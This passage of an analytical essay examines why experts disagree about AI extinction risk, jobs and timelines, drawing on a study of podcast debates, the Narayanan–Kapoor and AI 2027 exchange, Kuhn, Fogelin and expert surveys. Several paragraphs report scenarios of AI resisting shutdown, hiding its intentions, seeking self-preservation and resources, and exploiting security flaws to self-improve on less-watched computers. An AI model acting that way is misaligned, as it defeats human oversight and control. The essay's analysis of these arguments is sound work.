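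About 85% of the roots of disagreement about extinction are questions of fact, forecast or cause, which evidence can in principle settle. The share is about 93% for jobs and 60% for companionship.

Guests often cite facts but seldom disagree about them. Facts make up more than a third of the premises in all three debates, but less than a tenth of the roots of disagreement about jobs and companionship. Optimists and pessimists mostly accept each other's facts, or at least don't contest them, but draw different conclusions. Giving each side more facts about the present may therefore do little to reduce their disagreement.

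Some disagreements between experts look easy to settle. The economist Paul Krugman said that robots weren't taking all our jobs, so he saw no need for a universal basic income at the time. The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace routine office jobs, and that job losses would be modest for five years and then rise quickly. Employment figures can test their claims about the present, and later figures can test Lee's forecast.

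Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both think automation will eliminate jobs. Altman expects new jobs to follow and society to become much richer, while Dalio expects inequality to widen unless governments act. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks a change that is good on average can still be an emergency if it harms many people. Wage data could show how many people lose out, but it would not settle how much weight to give their losses.

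Values play a larger part in the debate about companionship than in the other two debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI personas on dating apps because he values human company more. He didn't question figures like Kuyda's, and better measurements of mood wouldn't answer his objection. Even so, the share of disagreements about companionship that are rooted in values isn't significantly above its base rate, and causal roots are still more common.

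### Whether evidence can settle a causal dispute

Researchers can test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others. Nobody can compare many worlds that built superintelligence with many that didn't, so claims about what superintelligence would cause are very hard to test, even though they can be true or false.

Truong and colleagues found that one contrast, which they call design or emergence, runs through the causal disagreements about extinction. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and whose behaviour people decide, while pessimists tend to see it as the product of a process that can create abilities and goals nobody chose. Five guests, for example, argued that humans seek dominance because they evolved to, and that AI won't seek it because people design AI. Twelve argued that a very capable system with the wrong goals would displace humanity, often because preserving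 itself and acquiring resources would help it achieve those goals.

Experiments can test parts of this dispute. If an AI system resists being switched off when nobody trained it to, that counts against the idea that only evolution produces such behaviour. But an optimist can answer that better design will fix the problem. If the system behaves well, Yampolskiy can answer that it may be hiding its intentions. Each side expects some unwelcome results, so a single experiment changes its view only a little.

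In the 2025 version of the study, Truong and colleagues accepted that some causal questions are harder to settle than others. They thought research could test the effects of regulation directly, but could only narrow the disagreement about whether safeguards will work. They thought evidence could do little to resolve whether the danger lies in advanced AI itself or in how people misuse it. That last question was one of the three largest themes, which together made up nearly half of the causal roots. They were probably too pessimistic about it, because a system that causes serious harm when nobody is misusing it would be evidence that misuse isn't the whole problem. Still, their own analysis doesn't support the assumption that evidence can settle a question just because it is causal.

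There is also little evidence that people find causal disputes easier to resolve. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) asked 475 Americans to read about two managers who disagreed over a workplace nursery or a technology for cutting carbon emissions. In some versions the managers disagreed about whether the project would work, and in others about whether the company had a moral duty to do it. Readers thought both kinds of dispute made an agreement less likely, by 0.58 points on a five-point scale for the causal one and 0.87 for the moral one. But in an earlier round of the experiment, readers thought the causal dispute was harder to settle. In both rounds, readers only made predictions about fictional managers and didn't resolve any disputes themselves.

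A recurring disagreement about jobs is whether AI will affect employment as earlier technologies did. Eight guests argued that earlier technologies created new jobs or left employment full, and that AI will do the same. Others replied that AI affects work more deeply than any earlier technology, so the pattern will break. Both sides can accept every statistic about past employment, because they disagree about whether those statistics apply to AI.

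This is partly a question of what caused new jobs to appear in the past. One explanation is that displaced workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If that is right, new jobs will stop appearing once machines can do almost everything. Another is that people keep inventing new kinds of work to meet social needs and new desires, including the desire to deal with other people, and some of this work might survive even very capable AI. Economic historians can test how much each explanation accounts for. But machines have never been able to do nearly all human work, so historians can't show that the same process would continue under those conditions. Forecasters therefore have to judge how far the past applies.

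### What remains of the philosophical account

These results count against the idea that the disagreements are merely subjective. LeCun and Yampolskiy can't both be right about whether people can control a superintelligence. Yet beliefs about whether people can control complex technologies, or whether history will repeat itself, closely resemble the general views of technology that Fisher and Severini had in mind. The study therefore suggests that the philosophical part of the dispute lies mainly in how people choose between causal explanations when the evidence fits more than one.

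The study also can't show why anyone holds a premise. A root is the earliest conflict between two stated arguments, and the beliefs behind it may come from outside those arguments. Truong and colleagues made no claims about the source of the differences, which Fisher and Severini were trying to explain. LeCun's belief that people can control AI could come from his experience as an engineer or from his general view of technology, and his list of premises would look the same.

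None of the five labels fits a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments that AI could cause extinction as untestable speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, described a specific scenario in which an AI system finds security flaws, reaches computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself there. The models applied the label "factual" to the conflict over whether such arguments are testable. But Andreessen and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about today's computers and still disagree about whether this scenario is evidence of anything. Truong and colleagues themselves describe the dispute as partly about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence.

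The models sometimes generated new labels for such cases, which the researchers then had to change. For example, the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom disagreed about whether anyone can validly put a probability on an AI catastrophe. The researchers changed the models' label for this from "epistemological" to "evaluative". They relabelled only 11 conflicts about extinction out of more than 19,000, so the changes hardly affect the totals. But other disagreements about evidence, like Andreessen's with Yudkowsky, are counted under the ordinary labels, so the table doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

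### How reliable the numbers are

Two people independently checked 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found anything that the models had invented, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately, but finding and labelling the conflicts takes more judgement. On extinction, the two models that worked independently found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same label 85% of the time. This agreement is fairly good, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

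One such mistake, attributing too many disagreements to beliefs about causes, would favour the main result. Truong and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models made this mistake, and people may make it too. When Koçak and colleagues told readers only that two managers disagreed, the readers suspected a causal disagreement more strongly than a moral one. The base rates wouldn't correct for this if the models labelled individual premises accurately but identified too many causal conflicts between them.

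The finding that disagreements about extinction are mainly about causes and forecasts looks fairly robust, because it held in both versions of the study. Causes made up 37% of the roots in 2025 and 40% in the revision, and the shares for forecasts and facts barely changed. The exact shares for definitions and values don't look robust, since definitions fell from 17% to 4% and values rose from 1% to 11%. For jobs, causes made up 59% of the roots in 2025, when there were only 39 pairs, but forecasts are the largest group in the revision. The revision used more episodes and allowed several roots for each pair, which may explain some of the changes.

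The study probably also undercounts disagreements about values. In the 2025 version, speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated. When the models fill these gaps, they tend to add premises nobody would dispute, such as that extinction is bad. Two people can agree that extinction is bad, and even that its chance is 5%, but disagree about whether a cure for cancer would be worth the risk. Guests seldom say how much risk they would accept.

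Another limit matters more when asking whether AI will transform society. The models sorted guests by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic, not by how much change they expected. For example, five guests argued that advanced AI would save humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. They count as optimists about extinction, but they expect AI to be enormously powerful. The most relevant part of the extinction debate is how quickly AI could become that powerful. Ten guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, while nine expected AI to advance faster than safety work. These forecasts can be tested sooner than most of the other claims in the study.

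Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and in most pairs the two people never replied to each other. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, is a partial check. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The clusters are close to the contrast between design and emergence. As on the podcast, the two groups seem to share some concerns, since 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

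Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Few of those who replied were safety researchers, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme. The least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. If people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, explaining them could reduce the disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

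The clusters make the dispute harder to settle one question at a time. The beliefs in each cluster don't logically have to go together. An AI system with no goals of its own could still be impossible to turn off if, for instance, hospitals and power grids depended on it. If people hold these beliefs together anyway, they may judge the evidence on each question by what they already think about the others.

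## The argument that two worldviews collide

Narayanan and Kapoor think *AI 2027* reflects a different worldview from their own. They use "worldview" to mean a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions, ways of reading evidence and possibly values. The parts of a bundle support one another, so evidence on a single question changes little. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the dispute, experts' beliefs should cluster into such bundles.

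Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview centers on the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so people get many chances to steer it. They also hold that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that many readers find this "almost tautological", but they state it because the superintelligence view contradicts it and because they think contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

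### Two claims that are hard to deny

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who worked on *AI 2027*, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". They expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and emerge so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

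Anyone who accepts this can answer every bottleneck by saying that a superintelligence will get around it. Alexander and his colleagues suggest, for example, that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This answer is also close to a tautology, since a machine that ordinary obstacles could stop would hardly count as superintelligent.

Each near-tautology rests on an unstated claim that could be false. On the superintelligence side, the claim is that intelligence overcomes ordinary obstacles. It can't overcome some of them, or can't do so quickly. For example, even a very clever researcher needs five years to find out whether a drug prevents strokes over five years.

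Narayanan and Kapoor's claim depends on what counts as deployment. In *AI 2027*, the AI companies are among the first important users of advanced AI, along with the government and the military. A company that uses AI to do its research has deployed that AI in one sense, but it has no customers to persuade and little regulation to satisfy. If this counts as deployment, the claim is still true, but it no longer implies that society will have many chances to step in.

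### Talking past each other

Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which was his main crux. They replied that it wasn't theirs. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because it wouldn't remove the limits outside AI systems. They also thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to achieving it.

The two sides also meant different things by human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in such matters, so some error is unavoidable, and they believed that skilled people were already close to the lowest error possible.

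The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit of forecasting ability to lie at the human level. It also denied that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a city of a million will beat the best in a village of a hundred. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had reached the limit, but superforecasters later beat them. Evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for accurate forecasting, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum.

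Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because they believe human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, rather than from biology. It therefore rises as the tools improve. They asked whether Alexander thought they meant that a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections. Alexander used the history of ever better forecasters against them, but it is part of their case.

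The difference in meaning is real, but a paragraph of explanation removes most of it. That explanation creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If human ability includes whatever people can do with AI, then AI can hardly ever outperform humans, since people could always use the same AI. They avoid this in their original prediction by mentioning only simple tools.

Researchers could test both versions by comparing an AI system, a trained team with simple tools, and the same team with the AI system. If the AI system clearly beats the team with simple tools, the original prediction is false. If the team with the AI system does no better than the AI system alone, mastery of tools isn't keeping people ahead either. Alexander and his colleagues should be willing to accept the opposite result, because they concede in a footnote that people could already be at the limits of forecasting.

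### Scenarios and probabilities

The two sides' disagreement about method is harder to explain away. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. They write that "AI as normal technology is as much a prescription as a prediction", because in their view people and institutions can still choose between very different futures.

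Their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the same point by comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get them to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. It guessed from the comparison that they meant a delay of 50 to 100 years, but couldn't tell whether they would accept 25 or 200.

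Refusing to describe 2045 in detail is reasonable, but refusing to give any probabilities is harder to justify, because Narayanan and Kapoor do make long-range predictions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If they can make that prediction, they can also say roughly how confident they are in it.

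Their objection to probabilities is more persuasive when applied to catastrophe. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a reference class, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and that AI risk has neither. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero, and contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that the risk of nuclear war is hardly better known, since the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for one before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%.

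Alexander and his colleagues compared the dispute to the argument over COVID-19 in early March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen had called the two camps "growthers," who extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters," who doubted the worst scenarios because the world seldom changes very fast. The growthers were right, but one case can't show which method is generally better. Alexander and his colleagues mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. They reply that they are only asking people to act on their best guess and not assume that an uncertain danger is zero. That is good advice for a government, but it doesn't include a method for making the guess.

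### Whether these are paradigms in Kuhn's sense

The word "paradigmatic" recalls the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field normally work within a paradigm, a set of admired achievements that teaches them which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. When too many results refuse to fit, the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral standard by which to measure both. He had three kinds of difference in mind:

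- **Words change their meaning.** Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth. Afterwards they did the reverse.
- **Standards change.** Many of Newton's critics wouldn't accept gravity without a mechanism to explain it, while later physicists stopped asking for one.
- **People see different things.** Where followers of Aristotle saw a stone on a chain struggling to fall, Galileo saw a pendulum.

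The AI dispute shows all three to some degree. The two sides use "human ability" differently, and they disagree about whether scenarios and rough probabilities are proper tools. They also see different things in the same events. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make each stage safe before they could gather more data on the road. They conclude that the speed of real-world learning is limited. The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that AI has been learning inefficiently and could improve. Narayanan and Kapoor report that as evidence comes in on how fast people are adopting AI, each side becomes more certain of its own reading.

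Neither camp has a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense, because neither has a record of solved problems that trains its members and shows them how to solve the next one. The camps also aren't separate communities, since they read the same research, argue about the same benchmarks and write papers together. Their dispute better matches the period Kuhn describes before a field has any paradigm, when rival schools argue about fundamentals and each explains some facts well. In that respect, AI forecasting resembles a young subject that hasn't yet worked out how to test its ideas more than it resembles physics when Einstein's theory challenged Newton's.

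Kuhn thought incommensurable views could still be compared. In a 1969 postscript, he argued that people on opposite sides can learn each other's language, as translators do, and he thought scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity even when they apply them differently. *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* describes the shift to Einstein's physics as a long fight that involved data as well as rhetoric and philosophy. So evidence could still matter even in a true clash of paradigms.

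### Whether the disagreement is deep

The philosopher Robert Fogelin went further than Kuhn in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He argued that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they already share many beliefs and ways of resolving their differences. A disagreement is deep when the two sides clash over the principles that argument relies on. Both sides can be calm, informed, unbiased and consistent and still disagree in this way. One of his examples was abortion, where people can agree about all the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Fogelin concluded that argument can't resolve deep disagreements, though other kinds of persuasion sometimes can.

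Most of the AI dispute fails this test. The two teams wrote a joint statement, and the AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The teams also agree on at least one future event that would show that one of them is wrong, whereas no future discovery about embryos would settle Fogelin's example. Where they ask different questions or use words differently, they can usually explain what they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have had 8 to 10 moderated conversations with people who disagree with them, and that these went well.

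The disagreement about probabilities comes closest to being deep. If Alexander estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number is meaningless, a better estimate won't convince them, because they reject the practice of estimating such chances. But they don't reject all forecasting, and a good record could persuade them. If people made rough guesses about unprecedented events, and the events they gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, the guesses would be meaningful. Extinction could never be part of such a record, so some of the disagreement would remain.

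### Whether the two views can be mixed

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of both worldviews may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they expect to be "wrong wholesale" if they are wrong. Some people on the other side also reject a middle ground. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post addressed to animal-welfare advocates, argues that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows down, and in the other, superintelligence makes the world so strange that plans for reforming factory farms are irrelevant.

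Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took a mixed position of this kind on whether AI is normal. He accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biology were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government measures.

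In a reply that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their forecast for jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that society should strengthen its defences before it restricts what companies can release.

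The economists who expect rapid AI progress but only modest economic growth also hold a mixed view. They may be wrong, but their view is consistent, since very capable AI could still run into shortages of energy, land or customers. The hodgepodge warning applies to narrower combinations. For example, nobody can consistently believe both that AI will overcome every external bottleneck by 2030 and that external bottlenecks will keep its effects slow until 2060. Outside such cases, people can accept one part of a worldview without the rest, so they can be persuaded of one part at a time.

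### What would show the normal technology view to be wrong

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor claim to be stating a worldview but then defend propositions. That is true, but it counts in their favour because propositions can be tested. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they said they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like normal technology.

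When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose, and the two told new converts that they might have misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so a weak model is not evidence for it. By the same reasoning, they wrote, "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the essay.

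This is fair to most breakthroughs but too strong as a general rule. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade (by late 2035), the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. So a breakthrough that makes strong AGI more likely by then must make the view less likely to survive. For instance, if AI could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee does, Narayanan and Kapoor should become less confident at once, without waiting for the economic statistics. They come close to saying so themselves when they describe a planned warning system for AI abilities. They expect their claims about non-technological barriers to come under much more strain when AI passes certain thresholds.

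The condition about strong AGI is also hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not recognise AGI even after someone has built it. The condition would be more useful if it described the work AI can do, as their 50-year prediction about jobs does. That prediction would be clearly wrong if AI outperformed people in nearly every job by 2035, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

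According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan apparently said earlier that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period is almost over, and AI agents can now do far more than when it began. But people can still argue about what counts as "fairly general-purpose" because there is no agreed list of tasks.

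Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement (RSI) isn't a crux for them, but admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved". The two statements are compatible, since they can expect the thesis to survive RSI and still think that RSI makes it more likely to fail. But the admission means that RSI should change how confident they are, which makes it at least a partial crux. By July 2026, Narayanan was giving RSI as an example of a discontinuity that could end the framework. The two sides are much closer on this point than their 2025 exchange suggested.

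The prescriptive part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view can't be refuted in this way. If AI transformed the world by 2035 because governments ignored their advice, they could fairly say that the advice had been good, but their prediction would still have failed.

### What would show the superintelligence view to be wrong

Alexander and his colleagues also forecast that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, so they will have been wrong if it hasn't by the summer of 2035. They could still move the date. Kapoor and colleagues report that three members of the *AI 2027* team had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario, and of 2030, 2035 and 2033 seven months later. Lifland and colleagues have since shifted their forecasts to earlier dates, which suggests that they are following the evidence and not just postponing a failure.

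If strong AGI failed to arrive by 2035, that would also damage the superintelligence view less than its arrival would damage the normal technology view. Suppose proponents of the superintelligence view put the chance of arrival by then at 65%, and proponents of the normal technology view put it at 5%. Arrival would favour the superintelligence view by 13 to 1. Failure to arrive would favour the normal technology view by less than 3 to 1, because proponents of the superintelligence view had already given that outcome a 35% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore taken the larger risk on this question. But if their opponents put the chance of arrival at 90%, a failure to arrive would count against the superintelligence view by nearly 10 to 1.

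Neither dates nor slow change today can test the causal claim that self-improvement, once it begins, will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project expects progress to keep accelerating without a sudden jump. It also agrees that AI will remain a normal technology until roughly the time strong AGI arrives. Its members can therefore accept any number of ordinary years before that point, just as Narayanan and Kapoor can accept almost any number of breakthroughs.

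A fair test of the causal claim would begin when AI does nearly all the research at a leading AI company. If progress then stayed at two or three times its old rate for several years, because experiments took time or the systems needed data from the outside world, the superintelligence view would be wrong about its most important mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the main mechanism in their view if the company's systems soon learned to do almost any job without that data. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how fast progress has to be, and how soon, since otherwise either could dismiss an unfavorable result by saying that the rapid acceleration, or the bottleneck, was still to come.

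## The argument that interests, temperament and training divide the experts

Even a fair test might not end the dispute if people hold their forecasts for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some of the best-known participants think that others do, and one, Geoffrey Hinton, says it of himself. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, not technical disagreement. He said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". In the same 2023 interview, he said that mildly depressed people usually judge the odds of bad outcomes correctly, so he wasn't admitting that his mood had misled him. Mood also can't explain why, by 2023, he had stopped believing that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

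In an essay for his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen divides people who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", such as chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He calls the two groups Baptists and Bootleggers, after the sincere campaigners for Prohibition and the criminals who profited from it. He argues that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain the big banks, made them bigger. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in startups that AI regulation could harm.

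Each side also accuses the other of ideology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared fears of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that techno-optimism owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics, according to Fisher and Severini's summary.

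### The forecast as a strategy for power

The literary scholar James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that when AI companies warn of a machine that could end humanity, they present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build it. Investors who believe superintelligence would be humanity's last invention can also ignore ordinary measures of profit, which in his view is why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians pay less attention to harms AI already causes, such as software that controls warehouse workers' every movement.

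O'Sullivan thinks the forecast then helps to bring about the future it describes. Donors who believe it pay for research on AI risk, and the funding draws young researchers to the subject. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. Governments hesitate to regulate because they don't want to fall behind.

His best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. The episode shows that commercial interests can defeat a board, but the employees' forecasts may still have been sincere, because someone who expects AGI soon may also want Altman to be the one who builds it.

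O'Sullivan also observes that people have predicted human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. He thinks this timescale is convenient because it is near enough to attract investment and far enough to put off accountability. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found some support for the pattern. Of the 95 dated predictions they examined from 1950 to 2012, more than a third put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. But non-experts favoured the same period, and most of them presumably had no AI company to promote. Armstrong and colleagues also found no evidence of a more personal motive, in which people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

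The pattern fits current forecasts less well. If Lifland and colleagues are wrong about 2027, that will soon be clear, so their forecast does little to protect them from accountability.

O'Sullivan and Andreessen also disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them avoid regulation, while Andreessen thinks they help them get it. Both could be partly right, since a company may want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals. But if every position a company takes on regulation counts as evidence of self-interest, no position could disprove the theory. O'Sullivan says his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives, so it can't help us judge whether the forecast is true.

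### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's staff have an unusually large stake in AI's success. The company's shares began trading in November 2026, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day, though it later fell closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Three months before trading began, Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of US adults mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups largely agreed, however, about what AI could already do.

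Some of the gap may come from how Anthropic ran the polls, which Park describes in a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the pollster weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12–21% who did so on each question. When the pollster repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. These problems seem too small to explain a gap of about 50 points.

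The agreement about present abilities counts against the simplest accusation of self-interest, since staff who wanted to promote their company could have exaggerated what its products do now. Wishful thinking could still bias forecasts in a subtler way, because there is less evidence about the future to correct it.

Sacher and colleagues suggest that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. People who have watched their own jobs change this much may reasonably expect more change, but they may also be too quick to assume that other workplaces will follow.

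A third explanation is that people who already expected rapid progress chose to work at Anthropic. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, so they held these beliefs before they owned shares. Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by questioning recruits before they start work, and by surveying people who use AI as heavily as employees do but have no stake in an AI company.

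Interests can also conflict with beliefs. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which could discourage them from buying shares, though companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September over safety and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Hinton left Google in 2023 over similar fears. Giving up a job is good evidence that someone's beliefs are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

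### Who answers surveys of experts

Selection also affects surveys of experts. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about the future of AI, only 31% of those they contacted replied. They also recruited participants from conferences on AGI, which tend to attract people who think AGI is worth working on. If half of the people who reply to such a survey expect AGI by a certain date, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%, depending on what the other 69% think. The extremes are unlikely, but with so few replies the error could still be large.

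Published predictions have the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues mention that experts who choose to publish forecasts may think differently from most of their field, but they had only one piece of evidence for this.

Field found that some of the least concerned experts were unfamiliar with the arguments about safety, which may explain part of the split. Reading those arguments can change an expert's view. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, recalls that Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made him more aware that AI might threaten humanity's existence. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun has argued with Hinton and Bengio in public and remains unconvinced.

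The three prizewinners also count against the idea that training divides the experts. They won the award for the same line of research, yet two of them are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence and the third dismisses those dangers. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies a book about the dangers, presents the split as a sign of an immature field, in which experts disagree because nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to settle the matter.

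### How economists and AI researchers are trained

Training probably explains more of the disagreement between fields than within them. AI researchers mostly study how a system's performance changes as developers add computing power, data or better methods. They can get experimental results within weeks, so they tend to trust test scores and the trends in them. They often assume that these trends will continue and that people will soon find uses for new abilities.

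Economists usually study the output of a whole economy, in which AI is one input among many. They trust statistics on productivity, wages and employment, which arrive slowly but show what happened outside the laboratory. They often assume that the tasks AI can do, and the laws and organisations around it, will stay the same.

Suppose AI can halve the cost of tasks that make up a fifth of the economy. An economist can multiply the two figures and get a saving of 10%, or about 1% a year if firms take a decade to adopt AI. An AI researcher may accept the arithmetic but object to treating the fifth as fixed, because AI could do far fewer tasks a few years ago and will do more next year. The economist can reply that passing a test isn't the same as doing a job. Each has a fair objection about something the other's method leaves out.

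This may be why the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only modest growth even from rapid AI progress. In that scenario, any disagreement with AI researchers was about the economy, not about what AI could do. In the Anthropic survey, by contrast, the staff and the public seem to disagree about AI's future abilities but to have similar ideas about the labour market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

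The choice of economic model also matters. According to Park's summary, Anthropic put each person's answers into its own model and calculated the US economic growth they implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults. Even the lower figure is more than twice the recent growth rate. Either the public expects more from AI than economists do, or the model predicts more growth from new AI abilities than most economists would.

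Still, training doesn't determine anyone's view. Two academic economists, Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, helped write the study that produced these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the economic effects to take decades, are computer scientists.

### When expert judgement is reliable

Deciding which field to trust is harder because expertise works better in some fields than in others. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research by James Shanteau which suggests that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but badly when a problem is unique, when it involves people's behaviour, or when feedback is late or missing. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can learn from hundreds of forecasts a year. Someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level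 AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait 30 years to learn whether that one forecast was right.

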